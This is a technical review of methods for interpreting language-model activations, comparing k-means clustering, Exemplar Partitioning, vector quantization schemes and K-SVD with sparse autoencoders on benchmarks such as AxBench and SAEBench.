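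The figure of 39 is probably too low. The number 2.55 million matches 5,000 documents of 511 tokens each, so it looks like a count of tokens, and an SAE has several elements active on every token. The SAE's $k$ isn't given, but 50 would be an ordinary value:

| Dictionary | Average candidates per element | Share shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 64 clusters | 161,000 | 0.01% |
| 2,048 clusters | 5,000 | 0.4% |
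| SAE, author's estimate | 39 | 51% |
| SAE, if $k = 50$ | 1,900 | 1% |

If so, the comparison with 2,048 clusters was less lopsided than the author feared. The clusters' score also did not drop when their number rose from 64 to 2,048, even though the judge saw 32 times as large a share of each cluster. But the clusters also became narrower, which could have made up for the less typical examples. SAE elements vary a lot in how often they are active, so many would have far fewer than 1,900 candidates. The evaluation can't show how much of the 18-point gap is due to sampling.

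The choice of examples alone can have an effect of about this size. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people and language models five snippets, four on which an SAE element was active and one intruder on which it was not. They sorted each element's examples into deciles by how strongly the element was active, and took all four active snippets from the same decile. People found the intruder 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time in the highest deciles, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy could differ by up to 20 percentage points between an element's strongest and weakest examples.

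The same design would make clusters and SAE elements comparable:

1. Run both dictionaries on the same new text.
2. Pair clusters with SAE elements that are active on about the same number of tokens.
3. Sort each cluster's members by distance from the centroid and each element's examples by amplitude, and divide both into deciles.
4. For each trial, choose a decile at random and draw every snippet from it, including the decoys.
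5. Report the accuracy for each decile as well as the average.

Without step 2, a very broad cluster could be compared with a very rare element. At $k = 50$, the average element of this SAE would be active on 0.08% of tokens. The finest level of Motio's tree is a reasonable match, since its 2,048 clusters cover an average of 0.05% of tokens each. With 64 clusters, the average is 1.6%.

The choice of decoys also matters. Delisle and Tan test SAE elements against random inactive examples and, separately, against examples on which an element with a similar direction is active. The k-means equivalent of the second test is to take decoys from the nearest clusters. The judge would then have to distinguish "in" in medical text from "in" at the start of a sentence, so noticing the word "in" would no longer be enough.

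Paulo and Belrose also test more directly whether an element has one meaning. A judge sees five snippets that all activate the same element and has to pick out the one from a different decile of activation strength. If the element stood for a single on-off property, its strong and weak examples would look alike and the judge could only guess. The judge, Llama-3.1-70B, found the odd one 51% of the time when it came from the weakest decile and the others from the strongest, so many elements change or lose their meaning as their activation weakens. One could test a cluster the same way, with four members from near its centroid and one from its edge. Motio's evaluation uses only members near the centroid, where a cluster is most likely to be coherent.

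The choice of judge also affects the scores. In the ordinary intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for 56 elements had a correlation of 0.84 with people's scores, though people generally found the elements more interpretable. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was right only 27% of the time. A strong model seems good enough to rank elements, but a low score can result from the judge's limitations.

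### Replacing an activation with a centroid

A cluster that people can read might still play no part in what the model does. Motio's author tested this by replacing the activation of a prompt's last token with

$$x' = \bar{x} + \|x - \bar{x}\|_2\,\frac{c}{\|c\|_2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $c$ the centroid, measured from that mean. The new activation points in the centroid's direction but is as far from the mean as the original was. The model then continues the text as usual.

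One prompt was Java code that ended in "import java". Without intervention, the model continued with ".io.InputStream". When the author swapped in the centroid of a cluster for "org" in such import lines, the model continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", as if the last word had been "org". The other prompt stopped mid-sentence at the word "was". When the author swapped in the centroid for full stops, the model began a new sentence with a capital letter.

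This evidence is anecdotal, because the author shows two cases and gives no success rate, whereas Tamkin and colleagues tested their swaps of state codes on 500 random cases. The author also doesn't compare the results with other replacements. Putting in the activation of a real "org" from another program would presumably have much the same effect, since it also carries the information that the last token was "org". The two examples show that averaging over a cluster preserves the token's identity well enough for the model to use it, but not that the model treats the cluster as a unit.

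A more informative experiment would swap between clusters that differ in only one respect, such as medical "in" and "in" after a verb, and measure over many prompts whether the predictions change only in that respect. Replacing the whole activation also erases any other information it held about the context, so the swap would probably cause some unwanted changes.

### Codes in the game Crafter

The clearest negative result comes from Eaton and colleagues, who studied agents in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Their agent, IRIS, learns a predictive model of the game and encodes each image with a codebook of 512 codes, much like a VQ-VAE. If codes are naturally interpretable, some should represent things such as water, trees or tools.

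To find out what a code responds to, the researchers used Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to compute how strongly each part of an image is tied to a chosen part of a network. They applied it to one code at a time, masking the others, and cut out the regions with high values. They then turned each cutout into a vector with ResNet50, an image classifier trained on photographs. A code's consistency is the average cosine similarity between its cutouts' vectors and their mean. As a baseline, they computed the same score for random cutouts.

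Most codes scored barely higher than the baseline. One code reliably picked out the numbers in the player's inventory, and a few others picked out stone, grass or water, though even the water code had exceptions. Some of the more consistent codes had cutouts that fell into several separate groups, so one code could stand for more than one thing.

Some pairs of codes were more consistent when they appeared together. In the two most frequent pairs, each code focused on nearly the same thing every time. But each pair appeared in only about 0.1% of the images, and all the images for one pair came from a single episode of play, where successive images look alike anyway.

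The measurements may make the codes look worse than they are. About 90% of the heatmaps were zero everywhere, so the researchers dropped them. ResNet50 was trained on photographs and may work poorly on small pieces of a blocky game. A code for something that affects the whole scene, such as darkness, would have no region to cut out. Still, the researchers inspected many of the cutouts by eye and found no common theme in most of them.

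They attribute this to the training, which doesn't reward a code for representing a single object. The decoder always rebuilds the image from a combination of codes, and each encoder vector depends on the entire image. Training can therefore spread the information about a tree over several codes in any way that still lets the decoder rebuild the image. The number of heatmaps implies about 16 codes per image, each chosen from 512, so the agent describes an image with a combination of many codes, which is far from one-hot.

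Part of this reasoning applies to language models too. Their activations mix in information from all the preceding text, and the k-means objective doesn't favor clusters that match human concepts. But a k-means centroid has to represent an activation alone, rather than together with 15 others. Much of a language model's activation also depends on the current token, so the activations in most clusters have at least one obvious thing in common. The Crafter result therefore seems more relevant to models with many codebooks, such as those of Tamkin and colleagues, whose larger language model had many codes without a clear meaning.

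People did better with the codes of CLVQ-VAE, which gives each word a single code, than with hierarchical clusters. In a study by Garg and colleagues, participants guessed a model's verdict on a film review from a word cloud. They also agreed more about codes than about clusters, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 against 0.59, and were more confident, with an average rating of 8.4 against 6.0 on a scale of 1 to 10. But they only had to decide whether a group of words sounded positive or negative, and the researchers had fine-tuned the model to make that distinction. Across the codebook for RoBERTa, an average of 69% of the words assigned to a code came from reviews with the same verdict, where 50% would be chance. Many codes must therefore stand for something other than sentiment, or for nothing a person could name.

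## Regions built around observed activations

A k-means centroid is an average of many activations, and is usually not one the network has produced. Exemplar Partitioning, a clustering method that Rumbelow published in May 2026, instead builds each region around one activation that the model computed, called the region's exemplar. The regions detect concepts well, but a single region preserves little of the model's information about a word.

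### Leader clustering

Exemplar Partitioning is a form of leader clustering, a one-pass algorithm from the 1970s. If a new activation lies within a threshold distance of a stored exemplar, it joins the nearest exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region, so the number of regions isn't fixed in advance.

Suppose the activations are points on a line, the threshold is 1, and they arrive in the order 0, 0.9, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0. The first point becomes an exemplar and 0.9 joins it. The point 1.4 is too far from 0, so it starts a second region, which 1.7 and 2.0 join. Once the dictionary is complete, every activation belongs to its nearest exemplar, as in a Voronoi diagram. This moves 0.9 to the second region, because it is nearer to 1.4 than to 0.

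Each region also keeps a running mean of its members, but the algorithm doesn't use it to decide which activations join. If it did, regions could drift. In the example, the first two points have a mean of 0.45, which is close enough for 1.4 to join. That would move the mean to 0.77, so 1.7 would join too, and then 2.0. The mean would then be 1.2, and the first member, at 0, would be outside the threshold. With fixed exemplars, every activation the algorithm has processed stays within the threshold of at least one exemplar. An exemplar also comes from a known piece of text, so one can run the same text through another layer or model and see which region its activation falls in there.

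For real activations, Rumbelow subtracts the mean activation, scales each vector to length 1 and compares directions, as in spherical k-means. The threshold comes from a sample of activations and is the $p$-th percentile of the distances between pairs of them. At $p = 10$, a tenth of all pairs are closer together than the threshold. A smaller $p$ gives a finer dictionary, as these five for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

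| $p$ | Regions | Activations used |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 203 | 344,064 |
| 8 | 325 | 475,136 |
| 4 | 1,193 | 1,015,808 |
| 2 | 5,129 | 5,029,888 |
| 1 | 20,295 | 15,089,664 |

The algorithm stops when a whole batch of 16,384 activations (128 texts of 128 tokens) creates no new region. The dictionary may still be incomplete at that point. If one activation in 5,500 would still start a new region, about 5% of batches would contain no such activation. Because the algorithm checks after every batch, it would stop at the first of these.

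The final number of regions depends on the text as well as the threshold. With the same threshold at layer 12, conversations produced 73 regions, mathematics problems 62 and code 42. Rumbelow treats this number as a measure of how varied the activations are. The comparison is rough, though, because batches of shorter texts contain fewer activations, which makes them more likely to trigger the stopping rule early.

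### The effect of data order

The regions depend on the order in which the activations arrive. If the five points above arrive in reverse, the exemplars are 2.0 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1.4. The boundary between the two regions moves from 0.7 to 1.45, so 0.9 and 1.4 are now grouped with 0 instead of with 1.7 and 2.0.

To measure this effect, Rumbelow built five dictionaries from differently ordered data at each of three thresholds. An algorithm then paired the regions of any two dictionaries so that their means matched as closely as possible. A region's stability is the average cosine similarity between its mean and the means of its partners. Stability averaged a little over 0.7, so most regions reappeared only approximately. Because the algorithm picks the best available partners, even two unrelated dictionaries would score above zero.

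Two numbers stored with each region predict its stability fairly well: its member count $|C|$ and its coherence $c$, which measures how closely the members agree in direction. They combine into

$$D = \log_{10}\big(|C|\,c^2\big).$$

A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 has $D = 2.4$, while one with five members and a coherence of 0.95 has $D = 0.7$. The rank correlation between $D$ and stability was about 0.68 at each threshold. The 20% of regions with the highest $D$ had an average stability of about 0.8, and the 20% with the lowest had about 0.6. A researcher with only one dictionary can therefore use $D$ to discard the regions least likely to reappear.

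An exemplar's closeness to its region's mean doesn't show that the region is stable. In a part of the space where activations are evenly spread, any activation makes a typical exemplar, but the boundaries around it are arbitrary.

SAEs have a similar problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained from different random starts shared only about 30% of their features.

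### Concept detection on AxBench

Exemplar Partitioning did best on a test of whether a dictionary has an element for a given concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features and had GPT-4o mini write texts that include each one. The texts without the concept are mostly a model's ordinary answers to unrelated instructions, but the test set also has harder ones that use a related word in a different sense. Each concept has 144 training texts and about 72 test texts.

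A detection method scores every token in a text, and the text's score is the highest of these. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

Rumbelow scored each token by the similarity between its activation and a region's mean. For each concept, the training texts determined which region to use, namely the one whose scores best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Wu and colleagues used the same rule for their stronger SAE baseline. The results are for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the version of the model trained to follow instructions:

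| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means (supervised) | 0.946 |
| Linear probe (supervised) | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning | 0.937 |
| Word counts | 0.931 |
| SAE feature chosen on the training texts | 0.911 |
| SAE feature whose description supplied the concept | 0.755 |

The regions beat the SAE features and nearly matched the supervised methods, but they barely beat a classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations. Many of the 500 concepts must therefore be easy to recognise from vocabulary. Wu and colleagues say that the descriptions they used are biased towards single tokens and miss more abstract features.

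The comparison with SAEs is slightly uneven because Rumbelow built the regions on activations of the instruction-tuned model but used an SAE from the base model, as nobody had released one for the tuned version. In Rumbelow's first write-up, the regions scored 0.881, below the SAE features, so the ranking of the two methods has already reversed once.

The result also says little about one-hot codes, since the score is a continuous similarity that exists for every token, whichever region the token belongs to. A one-hot code could only report whether any token of the text falls in the region. If that happens for a share $t$ of the texts with the concept and a share $f$ of those without it, then

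$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + t - f).$$

A region that catches 80% of the texts with the concept ($t$) and 5% of the others ($f$) would score 0.875. To reach 0.937, $t$ would have to exceed $f$ by 87 percentage points.

The result does support using centroids as directions. The supervised difference-in-means method subtracts the mean activation of texts without a concept from the mean activation of texts with it. Subtracting the overall mean from a region's mean is nearly the same calculation, except that clustering chooses the examples instead of a person. The two methods perform similarly, as expected if the clusters roughly match the concepts.

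Building the regions also took less data. At $p = 1$, the dictionary for this layer needed 3.6 million activations, about 1,100 times fewer than the 4 billion used for the SAE. An SAE probably needs less data than that, since Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on 500 million tokens and found that many of the scores had nearly levelled off by 50 million.

### Overlap with SAE features

Rumbelow also compared the region directions with the roughly 16,000 features of a Gemma Scope SAE, one of a set that Google DeepMind released for the Gemma models. For each direction and each feature, Rumbelow listed up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens in a sample of several hundred thousand. A direction and a feature count as a strong match if their lists share more than half their tokens.

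| Regions | Regions with a strong match | SAE features with a strong match |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | 19.7% | 0.3% |
| 1,193 | 13.4% | 1.1% |
| 5,129 | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| 20,295 | 10.9% | 6.7% |

Even the largest dictionary, which has more elements than the SAE, strongly matched only one in fifteen SAE features. In the 203-region dictionary, about 40 regions matched 39 features, or roughly one region per feature. In the largest, about 2,200 regions matched 1,091 features, or about two per feature, as one would expect if finer thresholds split regions that each correspond to one feature.

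This test can miss agreement between the two methods. If two directions respond to the same 5,000 tokens but rank them differently, their top 100 tokens could have only a couple in common. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the methods find different concepts.

### What one region per token keeps

The results were much worse on tests where each token keeps only its nearest region. Rumbelow ran the 203-region dictionary through SAEBench with two codes. Both subtract the mean activation from an activation to get $x$, then choose the region $j$ whose unit direction $b_j$ has the largest dot product with $x$. The one-hot code records only $j$, while the other also keeps the dot product as an amplitude, much like a $k = 1$ SAE.

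The table compares the regions with SAEs for the same layer. The two SAE reconstruction scores come from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), and the other SAE scores come from Chanin, whose SAE has 16,384 elements with about 125 active at a time.

| Measure | Code for the regions | 203 regions | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | With amplitude | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Loss recovered | With amplitude | 0.52 | 0.99 |
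| RAVEL, cause | With amplitude | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| RAVEL, isolation | With amplitude | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Probe on one element | One-hot | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Probe on five elements | One-hot | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The first four scores for the regions are therefore not results for a plain one-hot code, which would presumably do worse without the amplitude.

**Reconstruction.** With an amplitude, the reconstruction captures a share of the activation's squared length equal to the squared cosine between $x$ and $b_j$. Explaining 53% of the variance corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.73. The loss score of 0.52 means that using the reconstruction raises the model's loss about half as much as setting the activation to zero. These figures use each region's mean as its direction. The exemplars score slightly lower because a single observed activation has peculiarities that averaging removes.

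**Editing one attribute.** *RAVEL* (2024) introduced a test of whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing the others. In SAEBench's version, the model reads a prompt about Paris, and the researcher copies some of the dictionary weights for "Tokyo" into the code for "Paris". The cause score is how often the model then gives Tokyo's value for the chosen attribute, such as placing Paris in Japan. The isolation score is how often the other attributes stay the same, such as people in Paris still speaking French. The overall score is the average of the two.

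The regions average 0.28. Chanin got 0.29 from both an SAE with shuffled decoder vectors and a random SAE, so the regions did no better than a dictionary with no useful information. A perfect reconstruction with no edit would score about 0.5, because it would preserve all the other attributes but never change the chosen one. The regions score lower because the reconstruction itself damages the model's information about Paris.

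Part of the failure comes from the size of the dictionary. SAEBench uses 500 entities, so many of them must share one of the 203 regions. But adding regions would not solve the problem. Even if Paris and Tokyo each had their own region and were reconstructed perfectly, replacing Paris's region with Tokyo's would change every attribute of Paris to Tokyo's. The cause score would be close to 1 and the isolation score low, so the average would again be around 0.5. The SAE scores 0.70 because it has separate elements to copy. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a supervised method that learns which directions to swap.

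**Predicting labels from texts.** SAEBench trains linear classifiers to predict properties of a text, such as its topic, its language or the profession of the person it describes. For the regions, the input is the fraction of the text's tokens in each region. For the raw activations, it is their average over the text. A classifier that can use all the inputs gets 78.6% right with 203 regions and 95.9% with the raw activations, so the regions reach 82% of the full accuracy. Finer dictionaries do better:

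| Regions | Share of full accuracy |
|---|---|
| 203 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% |

These percentages make the regions look better than they are, because guessing also gets many answers right. If guessing is right half the time, the regions' advantage over guessing is 62% of the raw activations' in the first row and 80% in the last.

The classifier also uses labels from the whole text, which can number up to 100 in a text of 100 tokens. Its input is how often each label occurs, much like the word counts used in a word-count classifier. So a score of 90.5% is possible even if most of the information in each activation is lost.

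A classifier that uses only one region gets 65% right, the same as one that uses a single coordinate of the raw activation. With one SAE element, it gets 76%. Chanin puts the smallest reliable difference on this measure at 3.5 percentage points, so the SAE's 11-point lead is reliable. Single regions therefore match these properties no better than single coordinates do, at least in a dictionary this coarse.

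### Finding a hidden word

A single region can be enough when one feature dominates the activation. Rumbelow used 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. For each version, Rumbelow clustered activations from 500 hint games, using only the two formatting tokens before each of the model's replies so that no token contained the word. Rumbelow then looked for regions that contained activations from the trained model but none from the original model.

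Rumbelow interpreted each region by ranking the vocabulary by how similar each token's vector was to the region's mean. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one of the new regions had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 of those it ranked first. For "book" and "song", the top tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians". The method failed for "rock" and "salt". The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so this many hits can't be chance.

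However, Rumbelow already knew each model's secret word when picking its best region. Someone who looked only at the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the trained model would have found the word for 13 of the 21 models. For "chair", the top region stood for "Sure" and "OK" instead. An investigator who didn't know the word would have to decide which of the new regions mattered.

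### Two colours in one prompt

Rumbelow expects strong features to separate first, as they do in k-means, and weaker ones only at finer thresholds. The word *verte* from the first section shows how this works. Suppose its activation is the sum of perpendicular directions for green, with strength 4, for French, with strength 2, and for adjectives, with strength 1. Its squared length is $16 + 4 + 1 = 21$, and its cosine similarity to other words with the same three strengths is as follows:

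| Compared with | Shared features | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| *vert* as a noun | Green, French | $20/21 = 0.95$ |
| *green* as an adjective | Green, adjective | $17/21 = 0.81$ |
| *rouge* as an adjective | French, adjective | $5/21 = 0.24$ |

If activations need a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to share a region, *verte*, *vert* and *green* can all share one. At 0.9, *green* falls in a separate region, and at 0.96 the noun *vert* also separates from the adjective *verte*. With ten colours, two languages and two parts of speech, raising the threshold this way increases the dictionary from 10 regions to 20 and then 40, but none of them represents French or adjectives in general.

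Rumbelow tested this on prompts such as "40 (blue) red", which consist of a number from 0 to 99, a background colour in brackets and a different final colour. Three colours give six ordered pairs, and each pair had 50 prompts. Rumbelow clustered the last token's activations at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared the regions with the true groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

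| Regions | Match with the six colour pairs | Match with the final colour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 29 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With three regions, the grouping follows the final colour perfectly. With seven, it follows the pairs almost exactly, and a separate search found a threshold that gives one region per pair. Even finer thresholds split the pairs, presumably because the numbers differ too.

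No region collects all the prompts with blue in the background at any threshold. "(blue) red" and "(blue) yellow" move directly from separate final-colour regions to separate pair regions. In a second version, yellow appeared only in the background, in half of the 200 prompts. The coarse dictionary had one region for red and one for blue, and the finer one split each of them by background colour. Yellow never got its own region, although it was as common as either final colour.

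With three colours, the pairs need six elements, the same number as a sum of three final and three background colours. With ten colours, there would be 90 pairs but only 20 separate elements, because the pairs multiply as in the earlier counting argument.

Tyagi, a commenter on Rumbelow's online introduction to the method, similarly worried that one region might combine happiness with yellow and sunshine, and another happiness with delicious food, so no single region would represent happiness. Rumbelow replied that the model might really have two representations of happiness, and that forcing them into one would then make the feature look neater than it is. That is possible, but the colour experiment shows that a concept can also be split across regions when it is only a weaker part of each activation.

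Tyagi suggested adding a new exemplar only if it is several times the threshold away from every existing one, and skipping activations that fall between the threshold and that distance while building the dictionary. Most inputs would then be close to at most one exemplar. This would make the regions more distinct, but each would still represent a combination of features.

The activations, and even their distances to the three coarse regions, still contain information about the background colour. For "40 (blue) red", the nearest region is red, the second-nearest is blue and the farthest is yellow, and the same pattern holds for the other pairs. Keeping the two nearest regions would therefore recover both colours in this experiment. But the distances don't measure how much of each colour an activation contains, and in a larger dictionary the second-nearest region may be a close variant of the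 nearest.

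## Dictionaries that combine several codes

A dictionary that describes an activation with several codes but no amplitudes sits between k-means and an SAE. Combining codes lets a small number of stored vectors represent many more distinct activations. Four codebooks of 256 codes store 1,024 vectors, but taking one code from each gives $256^4$, or about 4.3 billion, combinations, each identified by 32 bits. A single codebook with that many codes would contain 8.8 trillion numbers at $d = 2{,}048$.

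| Scheme | Vectors stored | Numbers stored | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One codebook, one code | 1,024 | 2.1 million | 1,024 |
| Product quantization | 4 × 256, each a quarter of the full length | 0.5 million | 4.3 billion |
| Residual or additive quantization | 4 × 256 | 2.1 million | 4.3 billion |
| Four different codes from one shared codebook | 1,024 | 2.1 million | 45.5 billion |

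The number of codebooks also affects what each code can represent. In the earlier example of 20 independent on-off features on perpendicular directions, a single codebook needs 1,048,576 codes to reproduce every pattern. Four codebooks that each cover five features need only 32 codes each, or 128 in all, but each code still represents a pattern across five features. With 20 codebooks of two codes each, 40 codes are enough, and each code marks a single feature as present or absent.

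### Product quantization

Jégou, Douze and Schmid (2011), in *Product Quantization for Nearest Neighbor Search*, cut each vector into pieces and quantize each piece with its own codebook. Joining the chosen codebook entries end to end reconstructs the vector. They designed the method to search large collections of vectors, where short codes save memory and time.

Dividing the coordinates into pieces, each with its own codes, would suit activations well if each piece held one set of mutually exclusive options. If language, colour and part of speech occupied separate pieces, then two languages, ten colours and two parts of speech would need $2 + 10 + 2 = 14$ codes, while a one-hot dictionary would need 40. But there is no reason to expect a network's features to match a chosen division of the coordinates.

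Suppose two independent features are each present half the time, and product quantization splits the plane into its two coordinates. If the features lie along the axes, two codes per coordinate reproduce all four points. If they instead lie along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, the first coordinate is 0 when neither feature is present, 0.71 when either one is, and 1.41 when both are. Two codes per coordinate can explain only 67% of the variance in this case. A third code, at 0.71, would remove the error in the first coordinate, but it would show only that exactly one feature is present, not which one.

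*Optimized Product Quantization* optimizes both the codebooks and the division of the space. In the example, rotating the plane by 45 degrees before splitting it would solve the problem. But no rotation can give every feature its own coordinates if there are more features than dimensions, as with red, green and blue in a plane. The grouped codebooks in Tamkin and colleagues' WikiText model also use a fixed split of the coordinates, although retraining may have adapted that network to it.

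### Residual quantization

Residual quantization keeps the vector whole and applies codebooks one after another, each to the error that the previous ones left. Starting from $r_1 = x$, as *AURA* (2026) sets it out for audio,

$$c_i = \text{the code in codebook } i \text{ nearest to } r_i, \qquad r_{i+1} = r_i - c_i, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i .$$

The first codebook is an ordinary k-means dictionary, and the second is a k-means dictionary of its errors.

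What a later code means can depend on the earlier ones. Let the first coordinate be 0 for red and 4 for green, and let the second be 0 for English and 2 for French. With three codes in the first codebook, k-means can give *red* and *rouge* one each and leave *green* and *verte* to share the third:

| Word | Activation | First code | Left over | Second code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *red* | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |
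| *rouge* | $(0,2)$ | $(0,2)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| *green* | $(4,0)$ | $(4,1)$ | $(0,-1)$ | $(0,-1)$ |
| *verte* | $(4,2)$ | $(4,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |

The reconstruction is perfect, but "French" is in the first code for *rouge* and in the second for *verte*. Editing also fails, because replacing the first code of *verte* with that of *rouge* gives $(0,3)$, which isn't the activation of any of these words.

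If the first codebook had only two codes, $(0,1)$ and $(4,1)$, the second code would indicate the language for both colours, and the same swap would turn *verte* into *rouge*. So a later code has a stable meaning only if the first codebook leaves the same kind of remainder for every input.

Most of the evidence on real residual codes comes from outside language models. *AURA* cites a finding that in speech codecs, which compress speech into codes, early codes mostly captured what was said, while later ones captured finer details such as the speaker's voice. Training can help produce this order. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) describes two codecs that train the first code to predict the output of a separate speech model. In one, the later codes describe what the first one missed, while in the other, Mimi, they start again from the whole vector. Someone can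 therefore replace Mimi's first code without leaving behind corrections to the old one.

In *Semantic Residual Vector Quantization for Sign Language Generation* (2026), the first code captured most of the information that identifies a sign. On one dataset, a score for whether a sample's nearest neighbour showed the same sign was 0.69 with the first code alone and rose to 0.74 as later codes were added. Each later code scored much lower by itself. The later codes for body movement were still used heavily, so they probably describe how a sign is made, which this score doesn't measure.

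### Choosing the codes together

Picking codes one at a time can miss the best combination. Suppose one codebook contains the numbers 0 and 6, and another contains 0 and 5. For $x = 5$, residual quantization first picks 6, because it is closer to 5 than 0 is. The remainder is $-1$, so it then picks 0 from the second codebook and outputs 6. The best combination is $0 + 5$, which has no error.

Additive quantization also adds up one full-length code from each codebook, but it chooses the codes jointly. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, so practical methods approximate it. *Composite Quantization for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* adds the constraint that codes from different codebooks have a constant dot product, which makes distances quick to compute. If the constant is zero, the codebooks occupy perpendicular subspaces, and the method becomes product quantization with a rotation.

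Li and colleagues' survey of quantization methods compares these codes on searches of a million image descriptors, using eight codebooks of 256 codes. The true nearest neighbour ranked first in 22.4% of searches with product quantization, 25.9% with residual, 28.8% with composite and 29.8% with additive quantization. Full-length codes therefore preserve more information for the same 64 bits. But search accuracy doesn't measure whether a person could interpret the codes.

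### K-SVD

K-means lacks two things that an SAE has, several active elements and amplitudes, and a dictionary can have either without the other:

| | No amplitudes | Amplitudes |
|---|---|---|
| **One active element** | K-means, vector quantization | TopK SAE with $k = 1$ |
| **Several active elements** | Product, residual and additive quantization | K-SVD, ordinary SAEs |

K-SVD adds both to k-means without using a neural network. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, introduced it for signals such as images. Like Lloyd's algorithm, it alternates between describing the data with a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, use this version, in which every element $d_j$ has length 1:

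1. For each activation, set $r = x$ and find the element with the largest dot product with $r$. That dot product becomes its amplitude.
2. Subtract the element's contribution, $r \leftarrow r - (r \cdot d_j)\,d_j$, and repeat the search until $k$ elements are active.
3. For each element, collect the activations that use it and subtract the contributions of all the other elements. Replace the element with the direction that best fits what is left, and update its amplitudes to match.
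4. Return to step 1 with the new dictionary.

If the remainders for one element in step 3 are $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(4,4)$, the new element is $(0.71, 0.71)$, with amplitudes of 1.4, 2.8 and 5.7, and the error is zero. K-means would instead use the mean, about $(2.3, 2.3)$, which leaves a total squared error of 9.3. The procedure reduces to Lloyd's algorithm when $k = 1$, every amplitude must equal 1, and the elements can have any length.

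Steps 1 and 2 amount to residual quantization with one shared codebook and an amplitude for each code, so they can also miss the best description. With elements $(1,0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, they give the activation $(3,1)$ amplitudes of 3 and 0.8, which leaves a squared error of 0.36. Amplitudes of 2.25 and 1.25 would reproduce it exactly. Some versions avoid this error by refitting all the amplitudes after each choice.

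Stanford AI Lab's summary of the *DB-KSVD* work quotes two reasons Bricken and colleagues had for preferring SAEs to such methods. SAEs could handle much more data, and a stronger method might recover features that the network cannot access. On the second view, an SAE's simple encoder is an advantage, because later layers of the network also have to read features by simple means.

### K-SVD against sparse autoencoders

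Valentin and colleagues largely removed the first obstacle. Their version computes the dot products between elements once and reuses them, updates many elements in parallel, and processes the data in batches. It learned 4,096 elements from 2.6 million activations in about eight minutes, while they estimate that the original algorithm would have taken more than 30 days.

They compared it with SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, using $k = 20$, 40 and 80. On Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 elements, it beat standard ReLU SAEs on SAEBench's measures, except for automated interpretability and one case of probing with a few elements. It was also generally competitive with newer SAEs, except on automated interpretability. Stanford AI Lab calls it competitive on all six measures, despite its weaker results on automated interpretability.

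The likely reason for the weakness is that many elements were nearly identical to another one, especially at small $k$. If the largest cosine similarity between any two elements is $\mu$, a sufficient condition for recovering the right set of active elements is

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big).$$

If two elements are identical, $\mu = 1$ and recovery isn't guaranteed even with one active element. Even if 4,096 elements were spread as evenly as possible in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, $\mu$ would be at least 0.014, and the guarantee would hold only up to $k = 36$. Recovery can still succeed beyond that limit, but at $k = 40$ and 80 this theory does not guarantee that a dictionary's active elements are the right ones.

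Valentin and colleagues also divided the dictionary into groups of increasing size and fitted each group to what the previous groups left over, much like residual quantization. This produced fewer near-duplicates and better scores for interpretability and feature absorption, but slightly worse next-token predictions.

Results were mixed on the image model DINOv2-B with $k = 32$. K-SVD explained 81.7% of the variance and the SAE 79.4%, and their interpretability scores were almost equal. A classifier using a single dictionary element was 89.3% accurate with K-SVD and 93.2% accurate with the SAE.

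Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the best possible. The results suggest that the SAE's simple encoder isn't a serious limitation. They are weaker evidence that activations are sparse sums, since both methods assume this when fitting the data.

### Several elements without amplitudes

Additive codes and K-SVD differ both in how they choose elements and in their amplitudes. Quirke and colleagues isolate the effect of amplitudes by using the on-off elements described earlier. These harmed the language model's predictions more than elements with variable amplitudes did, and some were very frequent but had no clear meaning.

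Such elements could arise if a dictionary encodes a feature's strength in binary. Suppose a feature has whole-number strengths from 0 to 7. An SAE can represent them with one element whose amplitude varies. Three on-off elements can represent the same strengths exactly if they point in the feature's direction with lengths 1, 2 and 4, so that a strength of 5 activates the first and third. The first element is then active at strengths 1, 3, 5 and 7, so it fires often, and a person looking at its examples would find no common property. Quirke and colleagues don't show that their networks do this, but it fits their suspicion that information from weak activations had moved into the very frequent elements.

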